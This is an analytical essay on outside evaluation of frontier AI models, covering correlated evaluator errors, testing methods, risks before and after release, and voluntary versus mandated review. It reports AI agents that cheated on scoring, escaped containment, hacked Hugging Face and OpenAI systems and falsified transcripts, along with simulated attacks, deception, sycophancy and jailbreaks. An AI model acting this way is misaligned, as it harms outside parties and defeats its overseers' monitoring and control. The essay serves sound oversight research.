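| 1 | 30% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second evaluator lowers the miss rate from 30% to 19.5%, half the reduction it would bring if the two evaluators' misses were uncorrelated.

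Medical researchers have measured how often two doctors disagree about the same patient, but there seems to be no comparable figure for AI evaluators. Researchers could get one by planting known faults in test models and recording which evaluators find them. For now, we can only look at the many things the evaluators have in common.

When AISI and the security company Irregular tested models with larger token budgets, they found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allowed. Two evaluators who followed the usual practice would have underestimated the same models on the same long tasks, and their agreement would have seemed to confirm the mistaken results.

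The developer also influences both evaluations. It usually gives every evaluator the same version of the model, the same kind of access and the same few days. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its coding software for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, and it gave SecureBio suggestions for getting the best performance from the model. This advice presumably improves both evaluations, but if it leaves something out, both evaluators may miss it. METR's conclusion about the model's capabilities also depended partly on scores from OpenAI, so a mistake in those scores could have misled both METR and OpenAI. A model that recognises one evaluator's scenarios will probably recognise similar scenarios from another.

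Two evaluators whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 because of these shared influences will together miss 19.5% of dangers. If three more weeks and access to the model's internals would get the first evaluator's miss rate below that, the extra time and access are a better use of money and scarce evaluators than a second short evaluation. The first evaluator would have to get down to 9% if the second evaluator's errors were independent.

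A second evaluator also adds false alarms. If each evaluator wrongly flags 10% of safe models and either one can block a release, together they would block 19% of safe models if their errors are independent and 14.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Greater independence therefore helps evaluators catch more dangerous models but also leads them to block more safe ones. They could reduce the number of safe models blocked by examining disputed findings together before anyone acts on them.

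### More of the same tests, or different ones

GPT-6 Astra provides the best recent example of a second method revealing something the first did not. OpenAI took the hardest problems from a set of hacking exercises and planted an easier route to the answer in nearby systems that the models had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those systems in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, while Astra never attacked them.

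AISI built a different test, which simulated difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went beyond its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. For example, it tried to slip malicious code into simulated open-source projects and created false identities to deceive their developers. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

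The two tests gave conflicting results on whether Astra is an improvement. Astra did far better than its predecessor in OpenAI's test, but on September 28, AISI reported that it carried out these simulated attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI acknowledges that its own test covered only two planted systems and that a rate of zero there is weak evidence about other tasks. Running that test another 10,000 times would have given a more precise rate for those two systems without showing how Astra behaves elsewhere.

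The difference came more from the method than from the organisation. AISI also ran its older tests for sabotage of safety research on Astra and found none. Its new finding is weakened by the fact that Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected the model's behaviour. A developer could reasonably argue that the 12% rate exaggerates the danger, but the matter would still need investigating.

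A calculation shows when a new method is more useful than further tests with the same one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a method can't reveal a particular danger however many tests the evaluator runs, and that otherwise each test reveals it with probability 0.001. After n tests, the chance of having missed the danger is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.999ⁿ. The alternative is to divide the same number of tests equally between two such methods whose blind spots are independent.

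| Total number of tests | Chance of missing the danger with one method | Chance of missing it with two methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 47% |
| 3,000 | 24% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 4% |
| 100,000 | 20% | 4% |

With 1,000 tests the choice hardly matters, because either evaluation is too small. With 10,000, the single method has nearly reached its limit, and the next 90,000 tests add almost nothing. The numbers are invented, but most methods with a blind spot will show the same pattern.

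Running more of the same tests is therefore useful while chance is the main source of doubt. This happens when an evaluator has done only a few dozen runs, or when a score is so close to a threshold that another sample could move it to the other side. AISI has published a tool that continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise enough. Repeating a developer's own tests is also useful if someone suspects a mistake or selective reporting.

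More runs won't always narrow a wide range of estimates, though. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied so much because the model cheated, and running the same tasks again would mostly have produced more cheating. METR would have needed tasks that were harder to cheat on.

If the first evaluator has run thousands of tests without finding a problem, the second should try something different, such as using another kind of scenario, fine-tuning the model, examining its internals or watching for behaviour outside the task. AISI's *Incident Report* shows the value of this last approach. In July 2026, AISI's security team happened to notice unusual data transfers during a routine hacking evaluation, which led to the discovery that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

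The second evaluator doesn't have to be as good as the first. If the first misses 30% of dangers, a second that misses 65%, with errors statistically independent of the first's, adds as much as one that also misses 30% but whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's. A law that required two evaluations without saying how they should differ might result in two organisations running similar benchmarks through the same interface in the same week. A better law would require the second evaluator to choose its own tests and to have some access that the first lacked.

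## Risks that arise before and after the moment of release

Even a perfect evaluation just before release would cover the model only as it stood that day. It could prevent harm from releasing that version, but it would come too late to prevent harm from earlier use by the developer, who may have been using the model for months. The model and the ways people use it will also keep changing after release, which can cause harm that the evaluation did not cover.

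### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents ran on a research prototype and the rest, as far as METR could tell, on GPT-5.6 Sol. In an update on July 28, OpenAI (2026) said that it had never intended to release the prototype. A rule requiring one evaluation before release would therefore never have applied to the prototype.

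OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was running hacking exercises to learn what its models could do and what safeguards they would need. The agents were supposed to work separately and without open internet access. Some exercises may have had no solution, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave each other messages, got online and began attacking outside systems.

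| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access |
| July 4–8 | Agent activity causes an outage; OpenAI removes exposed credentials, rebuilds the affected service and resumes testing; the agents get back online |
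| July 10–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread across its servers |
| July 13–19 | Agents break into OpenAI's own research infrastructure |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19–21 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate, stop the tests and disclose its involvement |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They also gained a foothold in a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data or its products.

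An evaluator who tested only a customer version might have seen very little of this behaviour. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks infrastructure during these exercises and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software.

GPT-5.6 Sol was released, and METR found in its evaluation that the model often cheated on tests, so outsiders had noticed the relevant tendency in one of the two models. But knowing that a model cheats isn't enough to tell whether the developer's test environment can contain it.

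### What the investigators could establish

Investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary cause, but METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the exercises would be scored, since they could already work out the answers but expected the scorer to reject them. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack.

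The investigators estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. METR found only small, obvious falsifications and thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages themselves. It couldn't rule this out, partly because agents later gained administrator access to the cluster that ran the message board.

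METR did much of its reading with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and couldn't rule out that Sol had misled it. The investigation didn't cover the earlier incidents in training or the later break-in at OpenAI, so METR and Redwood couldn't check OpenAI's account of what its staff noticed in May.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such behaviour. The Decoder reports that investigators would need to search the training data for similar incidents and, ideally, remove parts of that data to see how the model's behaviour changes. An evaluator who receives a finished model a week before launch cannot do either.

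Testing can be dangerous when evaluators reduce a model's safeguards and give it hard hacking tasks, as OpenAI was doing in July. Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release, and AISI had an incident in July too. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent a repeat. A law that requires more tests of this kind should also say how securely the tester must contain the model.

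### Models that only the developer uses

Developers use their own models to write code, run experiments and monitor other models. An agent doing this work may have access that no customer has, including to source code, safety tests and large amounts of computing power. If the agent behaves badly, it could weaken a safeguard or leak a model's weights, even if the company never releases the agent.

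METR's assessment of four companies in early 2026 found this risk real but still limited. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) summarises its conclusion that agents at all four had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which they would pursue goals of their own. The agents were too bad at key parts of the process to do meaningful damage yet. METR published the report in May, and by July 19 OpenAI's agents had administrator control of a research cluster. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the July agents ran in a test with reduced safeguards, but METR's reassurance was useful for only a short time.

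In its June progress report, METR (2026) argued that periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising for this kind of risk than assessing one model at its public release.

Internal models also speed up the development of their successors. The best public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week investigation. According to its conclusions, quoted at length in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's rate of progress on well-specified tasks was about twice what it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

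METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. With significant uncertainty, it attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, which humans still directed.

The AI systems behind the acceleration were unreleased, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. One of them, codenamed Model 2, finished training in July and was still unreleased as of METR's November account. Anthropic could therefore use it for at least three months without a release to trigger an evaluation, long enough at twice the old pace to do research that used to take six months.

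*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a personal essay by a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, estimates that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require researchers to be about ten times as productive. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more training compute, so researchers would have to find algorithmic improvements perhaps two to three times as fast. This takes both their work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the work done, and researchers would have to be four to nine times as productive. Cotra's estimate is higher because easy ideas run out.

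Anthropic staff who used the best internal model estimated their own gain at about 12 times. Such self-reports are hard to interpret, and Cotra's model is very simple, so the agreement between them may be partly luck. But even a much smaller gain would be a large effect from models the public had never used. A pre-release evaluation designed to prevent misuse by customers would not measure this effect.

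The danger of faster research is that people have less time to find a fault in one model before that model helps to build the next. The speed isn't harmful in itself, and it may bring the benefits of AI sooner. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

Documents published at release can help a little. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 included an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times, about six weeks before METR's report. The public learned this because Anthropic happened to release a model and chose to include the estimate.

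### New jailbreaks and the Fable 5 directive

A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Many are found only after release, even though the weakness was already there, because far more people are then looking. Suppose a skilled person has a 0.1% chance of finding a particular jailbreak in a day. Twenty such testers working for ten days have about an 18% chance of finding it. After release, 10,000 such people trying for one day are almost certain to find it.

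*Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Redeployed* (Qureshi, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, alongside Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with different safeguards. A jailbreaker known as Pliny soon posted an alleged bypass. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic found no evidence that anyone got past its strongest safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. VPNCentral adds that talking a model out of a refusal is easier than defeating the separate filter that blocks high-risk requests.

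At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive. In a statement that Willison (2026) quoted the next day, the company said the directive cited national security and ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To make sure it complied, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

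The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, which it described as narrow and non-universal. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned with tighter safeguards.

The weakness probably existed on launch day, so a better evaluation before release could have found it. But finding it would not have settled what to do, because every frontier model probably has some jailbreak. The government never published the evidence that would show whether this one was worse than usual, so the case is poor evidence that Fable 5 was too dangerous to release. It does show that weaknesses can be discovered after release.

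### Updates to the model or its instructions

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

The update had passed OpenAI's checks. The company said afterwards that its automated tests looked good and that the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the launch checks included no specific test for flattery, and OpenAI decided to release the update.

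The GPT-4o update came almost a year after the model's first release in May 2024. Under a one-evaluation rule, the outside evaluator would have finished long before the update. A rule that required a new evaluation after a "material" change might not have helped either, because the update did not make the model notably more capable and OpenAI saw it as an improvement in personality.

Changes can also come almost immediately. The day after Fable 5's release, Anthropic walked back covert limits on the model's capabilities (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). AI researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". An evaluator who had tested the model only with those limits would have needed to recheck at least part of the work.

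The hundredfold difference that OpenAI measured after the Hugging Face incident came from the instructions and software around the model. Engineers can edit these in an afternoon, so a rule that applies only to newly trained models would miss some of the most important changes.

### New tools and larger computing budgets

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, METR's predecessor tested early versions of the model, but not the final one. Nine days after the release, OpenAI announced plugins, which let the model browse the web, run code and use other companies' services, at first for a small group of users. With the right tools, a model can send a fraudulent message instead of only telling someone how to send it.

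OpenAI must already have been planning the plugins when it launched the model, because they came only nine days later. An evaluator who knew about the plan could have tested the model with similar tools. Such testing works less well for a service that another company invents a year later.

Computing budgets grow too, and AISI's hacking tests showed how much a larger token limit can change a result. The Hugging Face agents also put unusually high effort into reasoning, which OpenAI considers a main driver of the incident. The agents pooled the computing power of separate runs by sharing what they found. An evaluator who tested one agent at a time on a modest budget would have underestimated what they could do together.

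An evaluator can allow for growth in users' computing budgets by testing with a larger budget than they have today, but someone has to guess how much larger. As computing gets cheaper, a criminal group may be able to afford a run while the model is still in service that only a government could afford at launch.

### Altered copies of open-weight models

Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, including a chat version trained to refuse harmful requests. That October, Pranav Gade and three colleagues reported that they had undone this training in the 13-billion-parameter chat model for less than $200. The altered model kept its general abilities.

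A good evaluator could have run the same experiment before release. If $200 is enough to remove the refusals, the evaluator should judge the model as though it had none. But people keep finding better ways to train models and connect them to tools, and they can apply these methods to weights they downloaded years ago. An evaluator can't test methods that nobody has invented yet, so a cautious one would leave some margin for improvement when judging an open-weight model.

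### Different users and a different world

A model can become riskier without anyone changing it, because people start using it differently. When OpenAI explained the GPT-4o episode, it said that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Flattery that would only annoy someone who wants help with a spreadsheet can be dangerous to someone deciding whether to stop taking medication.

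The danger from hacking depends on which software flaws people know about and which they have fixed. On July 19, 2026, OpenAI's agents identified a recently disclosed flaw in a machine underlying their test environment. They could not have learned about it from public sources before its disclosure, so an evaluation a few months earlier would have tested them against a different set of known flaws.

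The risk from an existing model can also fall over time. Defenders fix old flaws, and a model that is the most capable one year may, by the next, add little to what criminals can get elsewhere. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-weight ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. A later review could therefore justify loosening a restriction as well as tightening one.

### Which review could have caught each case

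| Case | Review that could have caught it |
|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Only an earlier one, of the test environment or the warning signs in May |
| AI speeding up research at Anthropic, October 2026 | Only an earlier one, of the company's internal use |
| Jailbreak of Fable 5, June 2026 | A better evaluation before release, with some luck |
| Tools for GPT-4, March 2023 | A better evaluation before release, if OpenAI had shared its plans |
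| Removal of Llama 2's refusals, October 2023 | A better evaluation before release, with fine-tuning |
| Flattery in GPT-4o, April 2025 | Only a later one, before or soon after the update |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5's hidden limits, June 2026 | Only a later one |
| Personal advice from ChatGPT, by 2025 | Only a later one |

"Earlier" and "later" mean before and after the model's release. The GPT-4o case would move to the middle group if the law treated every update as a new release. An outside evaluator with a test for flattery could then have caught the problem before users saw it.

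An earlier review might not have stopped the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble about six weeks beforehand, but the leaders who responded to the July outage did not realise what those signs meant. An outside reviewer would have had to find the same signs, understand them better and persuade the company to stop the tests.

We can't use the table to estimate what share of AI risk a release check would catch. A better evaluation before release could have caught three of the eight cases. Even if the eight were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 9% to 76%. They aren't, because we know only about cases that a company disclosed or the public noticed. Incidents inside companies are the easiest to hide, so the table probably includes too few early cases. A simple count also doesn't reflect severity, since a flattering chatbot counts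 as much as a break-in at another company.

### Whether developers can handle later changes themselves

Critics of repeated review can reply that developers already watch their hosted models and can act faster than any outside evaluator. OpenAI began to withdraw the GPT-4o update within three days, and Anthropic reversed course on Fable 5's hidden limits after one day. Neither company needed an independent review, because users saw the problem and complained. For changes like these, a duty to monitor the model and report serious incidents may well be enough.

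This reply is weaker for problems that users can't see. OpenAI had a system that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It covered many of the largest training runs and most internal coding agents, but not the July tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. OpenAI's actual alert came three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

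OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. No outside reviewer could respond as quickly, but outsiders could check that the monitoring covers everything it should. This is one purpose of the embedded assessments that several developers have begun to host.

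Companies' self-reports have also been less reliable than their responses to complaints. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and its framing of the questions.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less certain and called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded a factor of 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

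The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling that is plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in an early November securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra interprets METR's findings to mean that Anthropic had already crossed it.

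Even the outside review gave the public only part of the evidence. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

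Incident reporting would not have filled this gap, because there was no incident to report. No customer had complained, nobody had broken into anything, and the company's public estimate was still below two.

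## How many developers accept outside evaluation when it is voluntary, and what a mandate changes

Every large American developer of frontier models now lets outsiders examine some of its models or safety work, although no American law requires it. A mandate would therefore do little to increase participation among these companies. But they can still give evaluators too little access or time, or ignore what they find, and the public record is much weaker on both of these problems.

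### Who takes part

CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent agency, NIST. Developers frequently gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. The announcement gives only the total number of evaluations, so outsiders can't work out what share of releases CAISI tested or what it found.

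OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American lab was now taking part, but this left out Meta. Seven weeks later, *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* (Moon, 2026) reported that Meta was the only major US developer not sharing its models for review, and that it hoped to sign an agreement soon. Earlier in the year, however, Meta had taken part in METR's assessment of companies' internal agents.

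The table gives a public example of outside testing before release for each developer, or a dash where one is missing or hard to find. The last column shows each company's overall grade in an independent safety index from July 2026.

| Developer | Outside testers before a release | CAISI agreement by June 2026 | White House accord | Paris Call | Safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Apollo and UK AISI (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ |
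| OpenAI | SecureBio and Apollo (GPT-6 Astra) | Yes | Yes | Yes | C |
| Google DeepMind | UK AISI and Apollo (Gemini 3) | Yes | Yes | No | C |
| Microsoft | – | Yes | No | Yes | Not graded |
| Meta | – | No | Yes | No | D+ |
| xAI | – | Yes | Yes | No | F |
| Z.AI | Unnamed security partners (GLM-5.3) | No | No | No | D- |
| Alibaba | – | No | No | No | D- |
| DeepSeek | – | No | No | No | F |
| Mistral | – | No | No | Yes | F |

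A dash doesn't prove that nobody outside the company tested its models. CAISI may well have tested models from Microsoft and xAI without saying so, and Microsoft has a similar agreement with the UK AI Security Institute, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. The British institute has tested frontier models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines two years of results to show where the technology is heading, which is useful to policymakers but less useful for judging whether a given release was safe.

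*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* identified who ran 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards. The developers themselves ran 68% of them, so outsiders ran at most about 166, or roughly two per card. The same few outside organisations appear repeatedly.

Developers that publish their weights participate least. Anyone can test an open-weight model after release without asking permission, and with deeper access than outsiders usually get to a closed model, but by then nobody can recall the weights. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 shows that a Chinese open-weight developer can let outsiders test a model first.

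### What the companies have promised

The companies' safety policies let them decide when to seek outside evaluation. In the passages Charnock and colleagues quote, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both provide for external evaluation "as appropriate", while OpenAI will work with third parties "when available and feasible". The Frontier Model Forum also recommends outside assessments "where appropriate". Some flexibility makes sense, since a small bug fix doesn't need a month of testing. But a company that skipped an outside evaluation of its most powerful model could say it had followed its policy, and outsiders would find it hard to prove otherwise.

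The White House accord of September 29 is firmer about involving outsiders. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, committed to work with an external auditor or evaluator, who is to assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The accord may therefore not lead to any new tests of a model before release. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

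President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. But the text allows that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

In December the signatories added deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due a month later. The companies only "aim" to have a board committee meet by then (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The auditors' work has no deadline, so a company that hires its auditor by December 31 will have met the hiring deadline even if the auditor takes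 two years to report.

The November 9 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has different signatories. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The ten companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four nonprofit organisations also signed.

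ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers of advanced models promise to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their models, to disclose known risks, and to have ways of shutting a model down. The signatories also agreed to put evaluation results that aren't sensitive in a shared public repository, which would fix one of the problems with CAISI's count if they do it. Leaders from Japan and the United Kingdom attended the meeting, as did the US Treasury secretary, but their countries are not on the list of signatories, and neither are China, Google or Meta. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* says it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

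Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents. Together the two cover 14 companies, none of them Chinese.

None of this shows what developers would do if governments had no interest in outside evaluation. Tom's Hardware reported that CAISI's May agreements came a day after news that the administration was considering mandatory review. The promises to host embedded evaluators followed a summer of hacking incidents. Companies may be volunteering partly to avoid a law. If so, participation could fall once a law seems less likely.

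### How the scorecards grade them

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could do much better using practices that already exist.

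Seven of the 12 policies scored zero on internal audit. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, which would let standards fall across the industry if one company cut corners and the rest followed.

These scores measure what a company has written down. A company could score well with a detailed policy that it ignores, or badly despite being careful because it publishes little. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that scoring involves subjective judgement.

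The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to measuring practice. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. On a scale that runs to 4.3, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The other five scored below 1. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so it isn't neutral, although the graders come from outside it.

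Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Some of their low scores may therefore reflect missing answers more than bad practice. Mistral, which came last, objected that the index doesn't suit the way it develops open models.

Seven companies were also in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) a year earlier. Six of them have since improved their scores, though Anthropic by only 0.02 points, while xAI's fell from 1.23 to 0.65. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to the new index, leading companies are also weakening key commitments. A company can improve its score by disclosing more even while it weakens its commitments. The institute also changed its indicators between the two editions, so I would not read much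 into small differences.

### Access, time and what happens to the findings

A developer's participation in an outside evaluation is weak evidence that the evaluation was good. OpenAI, for example, gave SecureBio four business days with Astra, while the AEF-1 standard, which SecureBio follows, says that independent evaluators often need at least 20.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the work is rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that insists on three weeks may get nothing. The same imbalance can affect what evaluators write. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in.

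The most direct evidence of what companies do with evaluation findings comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), which covers 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identified 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, and for 154 of these (86%) it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

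A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company publicly attributed it to the finding. This test is strict, because companies fix many problems quietly, as Anthropic did within a day when METR's first embedded evaluator found holes in its monitoring. Many of the reports also came from academics and institutes that the company had not invited, so the figure could be better for evaluations that developers arranged themselves.

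The 86% therefore means that the public usually can't tell whether a company acted, not that companies ignored that share of warnings. Governments didn't make up for this. The Belfer Center study found traceable influence on policy for 40 of 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

### What a legal duty could change

Merely requiring the leading American companies to take part in outside evaluations would change little. Suppose 90% of frontier releases get an outside evaluation, 30% of those evaluations have adequate access and time, and developers fix the problems found in half of the adequate ones. Then 13.5% of releases are adequately evaluated and have the problems fixed. A law that required evaluation of every release, but changed nothing else, would raise this to 15%. If the law instead made 80% of evaluations adequate, the share would rise to 36%,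 even with participation still at 90%.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a mandate's terms matter more than its existence when most developers already volunteer for evaluation. Its existence matters more for a developer that has never allowed an outside evaluation, because better terms don't help an evaluator who has no access. Most such developers in the table are Chinese or European, so an American law would reach them only through their American business.

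People who have studied compliance disagree about whether requiring evaluations improves them. Bauer-Kahan worries that companies will test models for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent it. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they do an assessment only because the law requires it. Assessors then find it harder to get support for deeper changes.

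O'Shaughnessy's point seems right, but how much it matters depends on the minimum the law sets. If the law requires only "an independent evaluation", a company can buy a cheap one. If it requires 20 business days and access to a version of the model without safeguards, even a company that does the bare minimum gives evaluators five times as long as SecureBio had. Companies that now do more than the law would require might drop to the legal standard, but most current evaluations are so short that little would be lost.

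### Early evidence from Europe and the states

A company that declines to sign the EU's Code of Practice must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act, so companies had a strong reason to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole Code in 2025, but Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which includes the commitment to use outside evaluators.

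The July index suggests that a company can sign the Code and still be far behind on risk assessment. Meta, which did not sign, got a D+, while two signatories, xAI and Mistral, got a D- and an F. The three leaders, which also signed, each got a C+. This is a weak test of whether signing makes a large difference, because the companies differ in many other ways and the European Commission could not fine developers under these rules until August 2026.

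OpenAI signed the Code, but for Astra neither SecureBio nor Apollo got anywhere near the 20 business days that the Code gives as an example. OpenAI could reply that the Code doesn't make 20 days compulsory, or that OpenAI used other evaluators to meet its commitment, but the Code still didn't secure that much time for these two evaluators.

The American state laws provide even less evidence, because none yet requires an outside evaluation. A year after California's law passed, Singer and colleagues were still discussing which companies it should cover and how detailed the companies' safety frameworks should be.

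California's law could backfire because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a company breaks its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. This is a plausible but unproven explanation for the weaker pledges in the 2026 index. The law can't be the only cause, because Stelling and colleagues had found commitments weakening before it took effect.

Illinois will have a similar problem before its audits begin in 2028. From January 2027, large developers must describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. A developer could presumably meet this requirement by writing that it uses third parties as appropriate.

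### Ways around a mandate

No American developer has yet faced a mandatory evaluation, but companies already do several things that would let them avoid one, usually for ordinary commercial reasons.

| Route | What people have observed | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Complying in form only | Evaluations of a few days; promises too vague to break | That a mandate would make this more common |
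| Staying under a threshold | Small models that rival much larger ones | That a developer would shrink a training run to escape a law |
| Calling a new model an update | Frequent updates with no new outside access | That developers would choose labels to escape review |
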